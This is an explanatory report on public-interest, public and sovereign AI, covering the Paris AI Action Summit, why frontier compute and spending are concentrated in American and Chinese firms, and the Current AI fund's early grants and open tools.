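# Public-interest AI: opening AI development to countries and innovators beyond the United States and China

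## What public-interest AI means and how it became a governance theme

Public-interest AI is artificial intelligence that is built, funded or governed for a public purpose and remains answerable to the public, whoever builds it. The term also covers a policy movement of governments, foundations and nonprofits that want more countries and more kinds of organisation to help develop and steer AI, a field dominated by a few American and Chinese companies. They pay for datasets, computing centres and models, pool money across borders, and bargain for access to systems that others own. The movement gained an official label in February 2025, when France made public-interest AI one of five themes of an international summit in Paris.

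Much of the debate concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available at the time. Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and tuning them until the model performs well. Training is a large fixed cost that the developer pays before anyone uses the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, and its cost grows with every question users ask. Both require compute, or computing capacity, which is measured in chips or total operations. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and a few release fully open models, which also include the training data and code.

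People who can download a model may still be unable to use it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open weights on their own as "inert" because, without inference, tooling and interfaces, only a small elite with capital, compute and engineers can put them to work. People who call AI concentrated can mean three different things: few organisations can build frontier models, access to good models is uneven, or few people decide what developers build and under what rules. A policy can ease one of these problems without affecting the others. For instance, free weights help those who already have hardware but don't give anyone a say in how the next model is built.

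### Public-interest, public and sovereign AI

Any developer can claim a public purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of corporate structure, opens with the stated missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which promise to benefit humanity. If that promise were enough, these companies would already count as public-interest developers, even though the movement wants to reduce their dominance. In *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024), Klinger, a political scientist, and Hacker, a legal scholar, raised the same worry that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label, because profit and public aims diverge. The definition therefore also requires that someone outside the developer be able to hold it to account.

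Public AI is a narrower idea than public-interest AI. It holds that AI itself should be publicly accessible, publicly accountable and maintained as a lasting public good, like a library or a water system. Gimpel (2024), in *Toward public interest AI*, written for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, distinguishes the two and notes that public-interest AI need not be fully open, because the people whose data went into it have a right to privacy. For example, a tumour-detection model that hospitals train on patient records and never release could serve the public interest well, but it would not be public AI because the public would have no access to it.

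Sovereign AI is AI that a state can run and control without another state's permission. It need not be open or serve a public purpose. For example, if an interior ministry trains a model on its own chips to pick out protesters in camera footage, the model is sovereign because no foreign government can switch it off. But the people it watches have no way to contest it, and it plausibly breaches human rights law. Mozilla Common Voice, a crowd-sourced collection of recorded speech that Gimpel cites, serves a public purpose without giving any state control over AI. A nonprofit runs it for anyone who wants to build speech technology.

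Sovereignty can also be partial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* treats infrastructure, data, models and applications separately, and in practice most countries control one and import the rest. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that most products sold as sovereign AI are built on foreign technology. The idea appeals mainly to middle powers, countries such as Canada, France, India, Japan, South Korea and the UK that have real AI resources but no frontier developer.

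### Access, accountability and permanence

*Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, a white paper by the advocacy network Public AI Network (2024), gives the fullest account of what "public" should require. The Network credits the phrase "public AI" to a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. It argues that older labels such as "responsible" or "open source" AI leave so much of the development process unspecified that companies can adopt them without changing who benefits. The Network's definition sets three requirements.

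Public access means that everyone can use the capabilities needed to take part in public life, for free or at cost. Publishing code does not achieve this where the obstacle is language, distance or money. The Network has in mind public alternatives to services that companies already sell, low-cost inputs for developers (data, code libraries, compute), and new services, such as medical or legal advice, that the market neglects or would price as luxuries.

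Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control, from planning to maintenance. Developers must be required to change course when the public objects, so consultation alone is not enough. This may mean leaving some features out. The Network gives the example of guardrails against uses with a high risk of feeding disinformation campaigns. The paper mentions regulators, development inside public institutions, data cooperatives and citizens' assemblies as ways to exercise this control, but leaves the choice among them open. A regulator that can order a model offline would give the public a very different kind of control from an assembly that can only advise.

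The requirement of permanent public goods is mostly about funding. The Network cites Twitter and Reddit as warnings, because users spent years building what looked like a commons and the owners closed it off when they needed a return. To prevent this, someone must cover the initial cost without gaining the right to close off the result later, and someone must keep paying for inference. State ownership is the simplest answer, but the paper also allows for philanthropy, partnerships with safeguards, and usage fees set close to cost. It also reports a problem described by the builders of GPT-SW3, a Swedish public model. They had no public compute on which to serve the model, so they had to release it openly for anyone to reach it. They then depended on outside funding while commercial hosting companies profited from running such models.

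By this standard, very little public AI existed in 2024. The Network identified public compute schemes and a handful of public models, but for full public utilities, which would run everything from infrastructure to consumer service, it wrote "None, Yet". The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that gives people web access to the Swiss model Apertus and other open models, has since partly filled this gap. Taylor and Tan describe it in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* and want middle powers to expand it.

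### Four ways governments go about it

Governments have mostly worked with a looser idea of "public" than the Network's. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study, defines public AI as any government effort to develop one of four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models (with their data) and applications. The study excludes regulation and open-source projects without government backing. A year earlier, the same research group, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), had made public-utility-style regulation of private firms half of its definition. The 2025 definition excludes a nonprofit's dataset with no state support but includes AI investments by the ruling families of the United Arab Emirates.

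Their survey covers the UK, India, the UAE, Japan, Canada, the European Union, Singapore, China and the United States and sorts what these governments do into four approaches. Many countries use different approaches for different layers.

In outsourced provision, a government obtains AI resources from private firms. The pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource gives researchers compute, data and tools donated largely by companies. Amazon's cloud arm contributes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic contribute model access. India's national programme, IndiaAI, relies on subsidies and competitions for start-ups, and rents chips that its corporate partners own. Outsourcing is attractive because it is fast, but contracts can entrench the firms that already dominate, and a government that never builds anything may lose the knowledge it needs to write good contracts or rules.

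Networked collaboration puts public money into universities, research institutes and nonprofits, which make most of the technical decisions. New York State's Empire AI and Canada's AI institutes both work this way. Empire AI has a computing centre in Buffalo, close to plentiful hydropower. The approach is easy to start because the networks already exist, and it suits research with no obvious route to profit. Sitaraman and Parek doubt that it can match private firms for talent and equipment without very large and long-lasting commitments.

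State-corporate fusion occurs where the state is already a major investor. Chinese national and local governments supply venture capital to AI start-ups and hold stakes in them. In the UAE, members of the royal families invest in AI projects and also head government agencies. These governments can steer development directly, but outsiders find it hard to tell public benefit from private gain. Few democracies could copy the arrangement.

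A public option is a service that the state funds and runs alongside private ones. Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, for example, is open to companies as well as public researchers. Some public options are AI models, such as the UAE's Falcon, aimed at Arabic speakers, and the American AuroraGPT, a research assistant. Sitaraman and Parek expect public options to do the most for fair access and competition, if governments keep funding them and hire the staff to run them.

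They base these verdicts mainly on ownership, reasoning that inequality probably rises if returns go to shareholders and probably does not if they go to a public body. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence because most of the programmes were only getting started. Even a public option usually buys its chips from a dominant supplier, as Sitaraman and Parek point out, so it can increase competition at one layer of the market while reducing it at another.

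The approaches affect the three kinds of concentration differently. Outsourcing gets tools to more users quickly but leaves building and decisions with the vendors. Research networks increase the number of people who can build AI, though seldom at the frontier. Fusion moves decisions from a company to a state or a ruling family rather than to the public. A well-funded public option could reduce all three kinds of concentration, but public ownership does not guarantee public control. *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, by Cominassi and Bani, treats who pays for AI, who controls it and who sets its purpose as political choices, and argues that European parties should put them to voters.

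### The Paris summit

International AI diplomacy began with safety. The UK hosted a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a second followed in Seoul in May 2024. For the third, on 10 and 11 February 2025, France changed the name to the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair. *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes the change as a turn from risk management towards adoption, investment and inclusion. Safety remained as one of five work tracks, under the heading of trust. The others were the future of work, innovation and culture, global governance, and public-interest AI.

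Martin Tisné, the French envoy for the public-interest track of the Paris summit, had a contact group of more than 200 people. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists three problems the track was meant to address: growing inequality between those who control AI and those who only use it, progress confined to a few private actors, and missed chances on problems such as cancer because data are scarce and projects scattered. The proposed remedy was a global platform to incubate shared datasets, open models and forms of citizen participation that any state could reuse. The press kit presents this agenda alongside sovereignty and industrial policy. In it, President Emmanuel Macron calls the future of AI a matter "of sovereignty and strategic independence", and several pages promote France as a home for AI companies.

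The closing statement, as published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, contains no binding obligations. It sets six priorities, including wider access to AI, "avoiding market concentration", sustainability and closer international coordination. Signatories announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to reduce fragmentation among existing projects and support work on data, models, audits, compute and skills. Current AI, a partnership that started with $400 million according to Tech Policy Press, also launched at the summit. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promised further work on information integrity and transparency.

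That copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada signed, but the United States and the UK did not. A British spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on national security. The United States gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His speech suggests that the United States found the statement too close to regulation. So many countries signed probably in part because the statement required little of them.

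Ten countries (Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland) went further and endorsed *The Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025). They committed to openness, accountability, participation and transparency, and agreed that nobody should develop or deploy AI where it is incompatible with international human rights law, which rules out the interior ministry's protester-spotting model. They also set a deadline of 30 June 2025 to identify what each would contribute. Creative Commons (2025), the nonprofit behind the open licences of that name, wrote that the Charter "says all of the right things" but lacks wide endorsement and meaningful steps towards implementation. Canada, Japan and South Korea signed the main statement but did not endorse the Charter.

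The Charter also states that the main bottleneck is access to well-governed, high-quality data rather than compute, and it favours smaller models for specific local needs. Gimpel had also recommended small, task-specific models. This judgement is very likely right for a speech recogniser in a neglected language, but the Charter offers no evidence that it holds for frontier models. If it does not, a programme of datasets and small models could do a lot of good without changing who can build frontier models.

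### What supporters hope to gain, and where the aims conflict

Supporters of public-interest AI usually give several reasons for it. They want models in languages that companies have little incentive to serve, as Singapore's SEA-LION models do for Southeast Asia. They also want better public services, independence from foreign suppliers, and competition in a market that a few firms control. Some cite safety as well. The Public AI Network expects public developers to set high standards while private rivals cut corners. Others want a say in the rules for AI. The French organisers counted seven countries taking part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 taking part in none.

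These aims can conflict. A health ministry that wants the best available assistant this year will probably buy one from a frontier company, which strengthens that company and makes the ministry more dependent on it. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* adds that accountability can suffer, since citizens may end up receiving public services through models whose handling of their data no outsider can inspect. Insisting on domestic technology, however, can leave a government without the best systems. Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to widen their choices while keeping access to frontier systems, rather than treat sovereignty as an end in itself.

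Promoting competition in AI is in tension with national ambition. The Paris press kit criticizes a market "in the hands of a few private actors" and also expresses hope that Europe will produce the next international AI champions. A French champion would give European buyers another supplier, but for a user in Nairobi it might only change the nationality of the company that sets the terms.

Openness divides people who otherwise agree. Mitchell Baker, chair of the Mozilla Foundation, told Computer Weekly that delegates at Bletchley had framed open-source AI as a risk, and that Paris brought growing recognition of openness as essential to safety. That shift does not settle the matter, because openness has both benefits and risks. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, which helps accountability, but anyone who downloads it can also remove its guardrails, including those a public body added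 at the public's request.

Middle powers also have to decide whether to build AI alone or together. Taylor and Tan argue that collaboration is their best chance of keeping pace with the United States and China, and that it would increase their autonomy. It may do so compared with renting a model from an American company. But no single government fully controls a model that several own jointly, so a state that holds to the strict definition of sovereignty has a reason to stay out of the only projects it could afford.

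## Why frontier AI is concentrated in a few firms and two countries

The companies that build frontier models are nearly all American or Chinese, mainly because training and improving these models takes more chips, money and specialised staff than almost any other organisation can gather. These requirements mostly limit who can build the models. Contracts, company charters and governments also affect who can use them and who decides how companies build and release them.

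### Building, using and deciding

Very few organisations can build frontier AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, names the five developers that probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta. American companies own all five.

AI use is much more widespread than AI development. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Their access depends on a few suppliers and on the governments that regulate those suppliers. In June 2026, for example, the United States briefly cut off foreign customers from Anthropic's most capable models, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026).

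Decision-making is the most concentrated part of frontier AI development. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside shareholders can't outvote them. A trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic elects the majority of the board. Users in other countries have no vote. Halving the subscription price would let more people use Claude, Anthropic's model, but wouldn't change who makes the decisions. A new frontier developer in Canada or India would at least add another decision-maker.

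### Fixed costs and the number of users

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, base much of their case for joint development by middle powers on the difference between the fixed cost of training and the running cost of inference. If F is the cost of training, n the number of users and c the cost of serving one user, then:

average cost per user = F/n + c

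The training cost per user falls as the number of users grows, while the cost of serving each user stays the same. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $1.1 billion in 2026, which is $110 per user with 10 million users and $1.10 with 1 billion. A developer that serves only one mid-sized country therefore has to recover about $109 more from each user than a global developer does, or find a government to pay the difference.

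The projection starts from a single estimate of about $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the rate at which the cost of the largest runs grew between 2016 and 2024. That gives $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. At the 2028 figure, the two developers in the example would need $660 and $6.60 per user. These sums cover hardware and electricity but not staff, and they are very uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues repeat Epoch AI's warning that the method has significant limitations, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026.

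A developer also has to pay F again for every generation of models, because rivals catch up quickly. A government that spends $1.1 billion on one training run will stay near the frontier for perhaps a year.

### The natural-monopoly argument

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second network of pipes under the same streets would double the digging without reaching new customers. Abecassis and colleagues see a similar tendency in foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They argue that very high fixed costs and low serving costs lead to markets where the winner takes most. They cite Amazon's $8 billion stake in Anthropic and Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, as evidence that the leaders expect lasting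 advantages. But these investments show only what the investors believed, and investors in new industries often misjudge how long an early lead will last.

The fixed costs in the formula above can explain why there are few frontier developers, but not why there should be only one. Suppose two firms each pay $1.1 billion for training and split a billion users evenly. Training then costs $2.20 per user, compared with $1.10 if one firm served everyone. The market still meets the definition of a natural monopoly because one firm would be cheaper, but hardly anyone would change supplier to save $1.10. A firm with only 10 million users would be at a severe disadvantage, because the same training would cost it $110 per user.

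Serving costs weaken the argument further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, so the cost of serving each customer is far from negligible. A firm with twice as many customers needs roughly twice as many chips to serve them, which gives it little advantage over a smaller rival in inference costs. Water pipes also last for decades, whereas a model loses its lead within months. An incumbent therefore has to keep spending on new models to hold its position, but so does any entrant that wants to compete.

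The strongest pressure towards fewer firms is probably that this year's revenue helps fund next year's spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects growth like this to let Anthropic and OpenAI secure a larger share of the world's chips. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A developer that starts behind has less to reinvest and will tend to fall further behind, unless a state or a rich parent company makes up the difference.

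### Compute by country and by firm

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100 equivalents, which are the computing power of all the chips divided by that of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In October 2025, Epoch AI's data showed 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues, who reproduce these counts, say the United States has about 75% of world compute, China about 15% and the EU about 5%.

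These counts give only rough proportions because they come from a list of known computing clusters that covered 10–20% of world capacity in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Epoch AI has since retired the list. Chip sales suggest a much larger total of about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's newer data assign chips to the companies that own them, wherever the chips are. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes 71% of the world total at the end of 2025 to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owns about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' combined share was 63% in early 2024, and it rose during a period when governments began to worry about concentrated ownership.

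Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary because analysts count different things. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world total. Chinese companies use more than a million of these remotely, many of them in Southeast Asia. China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 5% in H100 equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts of electrical power, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Domestic production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

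Europe's share is also about 5%, and Europe 2031 expects it to be only slightly higher in 2031 under current policies. Five percent of 20 million is a million H100 equivalents, spread across a continent. That is about as much as Meta's AI lab alone was using in December 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading developers:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
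|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so a developer doesn't need to own chips to reach the frontier. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, other cloud customers and systems such as the one that chooses posts for Instagram. A public project could in principle rent some of that capacity, though mostly from the same American companies. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

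The spare capacity may not last. In a scenario by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of world compute, expand it a third faster than the total grows, and hold about 80% within five years. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but OpenAI's compute grew at roughly that relative pace in 2025.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, and it lies outside both leading countries. Stanford HAI reports that one foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind notable models. The United States leads in owning and using AI chips but cannot make most of them at home.

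### Researchers and money

AI researchers come from many more countries than chips do. Abecassis and colleagues examined the 100 most-cited people who list machine learning as a field on Google Scholar and found that 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes, for example, a Canadian who works in California, so it is better evidence of where a new project might recruit than of where experts work now. It is also compatible with Winter-Levy's statement that the United States and China have a large share of the world's top AI researchers. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person, according to Stanford HAI, but both have small populations.

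Money and chips are not enough without top researchers. Meta had plenty of compute and data but still struggled to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues suggest this was partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally recruited researchers with enormous pay packages and a promise of as much compute as any lab in the industry. Researchers want to run large experiments, so a country that lacks chips will find it hard to keep its best researchers even if it trains many of them.

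Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. This spending strains even their finances. In June, Epoch AI found that the capital spending of the five biggest was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

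Large-scale private investment has raised industry's share of AI computing power. In the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, that share rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The think tank Chatham House concludes that no middle power can feasibly match American or Chinese spending, and that shortages of talent, data, raw materials and chips also constrain them. Companies can raise these sums because investors expect a return, whereas a government that intends to give its model away or sell it at cost has to justify the same spending to taxpayers.

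### How far behind open-weight models are

The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is a rough measure of what people lose if they can't afford to train a model. Winter-Levy calls the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium".

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues estimated the lag at about three months for certain capabilities and more than six months for released open models in general. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described open-weight models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as not too far behind in quality. Several months therefore seems the best current estimate, though newer measurements could raise or lower it.

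The lag between open and frontier models matters more for some tasks than others. A town council translating letters loses almost nothing by using a model from last spring, while an agency defending hospital networks against attackers who have this month's best model may lose a great deal. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33–171 million AI agents working at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Open weights could therefore make access to AI for everyday uses considerably less concentrated.

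The lag could also widen. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press companies to withhold weights as models become more dangerous. In one of Winter-Levy's scenarios, leading labs learn to block distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can also restrict how the weights they release are used, as Meta did when it barred most military uses of its Llama models.

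### Cheap training runs and expensive research programmes

In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that seem to undercut the argument that cost keeps frontier AI in a few firms. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this includes the later stages of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

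Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost only about $175 million, roughly a sixth of the $1.1 billion projected for a leading run in 2026. This estimate assumes a rent of $2.50 per chip-hour and an H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed for this kind of work. At that speed, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have finished it in two and a half days. A public supercomputer the size of Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 comparable chips, would need about four months if it did nothing else.

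So a middle power could pay for the final run, but the difficulty is knowing what to run. Before a final run, researchers try out many mixtures of data, network designs and training methods, mostly at a smaller scale. Many of these attempts fail. Researchers scale up the few that work, find that some break at the larger size, and try again. The 10^26 operations include only the training of the released model, not this earlier work. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs, and other labs show the same pattern.

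Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

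Spending on the research programme is therefore a better measure of F than spending on the final training run. Even if only half of the $8.9 billion went to research, the total would be about $4.5 billion in six months, or $450 per user with 10 million users and $4.50 with a billion. On this reckoning, the fixed-cost argument still holds after Anthropic's disclosure, but most of the cost comes from the experiments before the training run rather than the run itself.

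The faster new methods spread, the more of the cost of a frontier training run a follower can avoid. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer that knows the new methods could match the performance of today's $1.1 billion training run for about $180 million next year and $30 million the year after. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have come fairly close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders.

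But the leading labs keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. If he is right, even well-funded competitors don't yet know how to get the same results from 10^26 operations, and a newcomer would probably need considerably more. McCandlish also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research on algorithms. That would favour whoever has the most chips to run them on, even if individual training runs stay small.

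A public developer with a few hundred million dollars could plausibly use published methods to train a model some months behind the frontier. To keep level with the frontier, it would have to fund its own experiments, and such experiments already cost billions of dollars a year.

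## Paying for shared data and open tools

A few hundred million dollars can pay for many things that frontier companies neglect, such as speech recordings in languages with few paying customers, though it won't keep a public developer at the frontier. Public-interest funds collect money from governments, foundations and companies and give it to organisations that make shared datasets and tools. Current AI, the partnership that France and its allies launched at the Paris summit, is probably the best-financed government-backed fund of this kind.

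### From pledge to grant

Martin Tisné, the French envoy for the summit's public-interest track, founded Current AI. He also ran one of its donors, the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network, as Kahn (2025) reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*. The launch announcement, MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists the other core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. Eight more governments joined as "country partners", but the announcement mentions no sums from them. These eight countries and France are all the endorsers of the Paris Charter except India.

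Current AI announced $400 million in commitments at its launch. France contributed €100 million, about a quarter of that total, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*, published in July 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* gives the target as $2.5 billion over five years, which left $2.1 billion to raise after the launch. Seventeen months later, The Next Web still put commitments at more than $400 million, so fundraising had apparently made little progress.

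Before Current AI can pay out the money it has been promised, it needs staff to choose projects, negotiate terms and check the results. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still advertising for its first chief executive in July. The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. They totalled $3.2 million for four organisations, or 0.8% of the money committed.

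Applicants have had no obvious way to compete for this money. Granted AI, a grant-listing site, describes Current AI's three branches: Fund makes grants, Build develops technology, and Bridge connects organisations in the field. In August 2026, Granted AI found no open calls, eligibility rules or standard grant sizes, and it advised applicants to contact Current AI directly. Direct contact probably helps a small team find partners quickly, but it favours organisations that already know the funder. Outsiders also can't compare the projects Current AI funded with those it turned down.

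### What the money and partnerships have produced

The four grantees work in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Their projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory in the Amazon, and software for auditing AI systems.

A grant for a language dataset pays for only the first step toward a usable product, in which speakers record and transcribe speech and agree on who may use it. A developer must then train a model on the recordings, and someone must build the model into an app and keep it running. In many languages, though, the first step has held up the rest. Tisné, who agrees with the Paris Charter that data is the main bottleneck, told Kahn that much of the useful material is not on the internet, and that governments hold some of it in forms the public can't easily reach.

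Collecting data also raises the question of who should own it. Bdeir accuses large companies of building multilingual models "regardless of consent or context", and notes that missionary Bible translations have become training data for some Indigenous languages before their speakers agreed. An open dataset would let any developer serve those speakers, but any company could also use their words. The Amazon project avoids this by keeping the data local, so fewer developers can build on it. Bdeir concedes that none of the grantees has fully solved the ownership problem.

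Current AI has also helped to develop products itself. With the Indian government's language unit, it made Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Its design is open for others to build on. Because the device runs the AI itself, Current AI doesn't have to pay for a server every time a farmer asks a question, but a pocket device can run only fairly small models.

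Alpha Chat supplies the application, the program that users open and type into. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled the chatbot in seven weeks, and Current AI launched it in Geneva in July 2026. Different partners contributed the model, the safety tools and the computing power. The model is Apertus, which is Swiss and fully open. Current AI chose it after evaluating open-weight models on where their data came from, how open they were, who governed them and how many languages they handled. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, from EPFL, one of the Swiss universities that developed Apertus, describes several features that set Alpha Chat apart from commercial products. The chatbot doesn't present itself as a person or encourage users to stay longer. It shows users how much time and energy they have used, lists the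 tools at work during a chat, and lets them delete all their data with one click.

Alpha Chat, which EPFL calls experimental, is the first product of AI Potluck, a 12-month effort to build an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. A second version, which AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* introduces, was out by the end of October. The quick assembly is good evidence that the parts of an open chatbot exist and work together, but it doesn't show that people will prefer the result to ChatGPT.

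Current AI's agreement with Sakana AI, a Japanese company, covers the models and software underneath such an application. They plan to build a shared open stack, a set of models and software that work together, for Japanese and for communities in poorer countries whose languages the developers of large models neglect. Sakana AI and Hugging Face, another early partner, were both listed as supporters when Current AI launched.

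### Why open weights are not enough

The conference version of *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of why anyone needs a fund to pay for open AI when companies already give away many capable models. The lead author, Joshua Tan, is affiliated with Current AI, so the paper presents the movement's case rather than an independent assessment of it.

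Tan and colleagues start from a difference between AI and ordinary software. A programmer with a laptop can download open-source code, fix a bug and send the change back to the project. The same programmer may be able to run a small version of a large AI model but can't afford to help train the next one.

User data widens the gap. After the initial training, developers improve a model using records of what people ask and which answers they prefer. A company that runs its own chatbot collects these records itself. If a hundred organisations each host the same open model, the records are split among them, and the model's developer may see none. Closed models therefore improve with use, while open ones mostly don't.

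Besides paying for inference, someone has to test a model for new dangers, update it and keep it online. Volunteers can't reliably do this work. Tan and colleagues compare the situation to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a guide. They want public money to cover inference, further training and data as well as the first training run, and they want publicly accountable institutions, such as the Public AI Inference Utility, to host the results.

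One objection is that commercial hosts already do much of this. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, Hugging Face, which hosts more than three million public models, reported in autumn 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by two to five months and cost a tenth as much. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A small company can therefore use a good open model without owning any chips.

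Tan and colleagues reply that such access may not last. They cite reports that Llama 4 will be Meta's last release in that family, and Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to withdraw the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code. These cases show that companies can change course, but people who have downloaded a model's weights still have them. They lose future versions, and can switch to other models as long as several other companies keep releasing them. The argument is more convincing when applied to people whom commercial hosts have little reason to serve, such as speakers of a language in which no open model works well.

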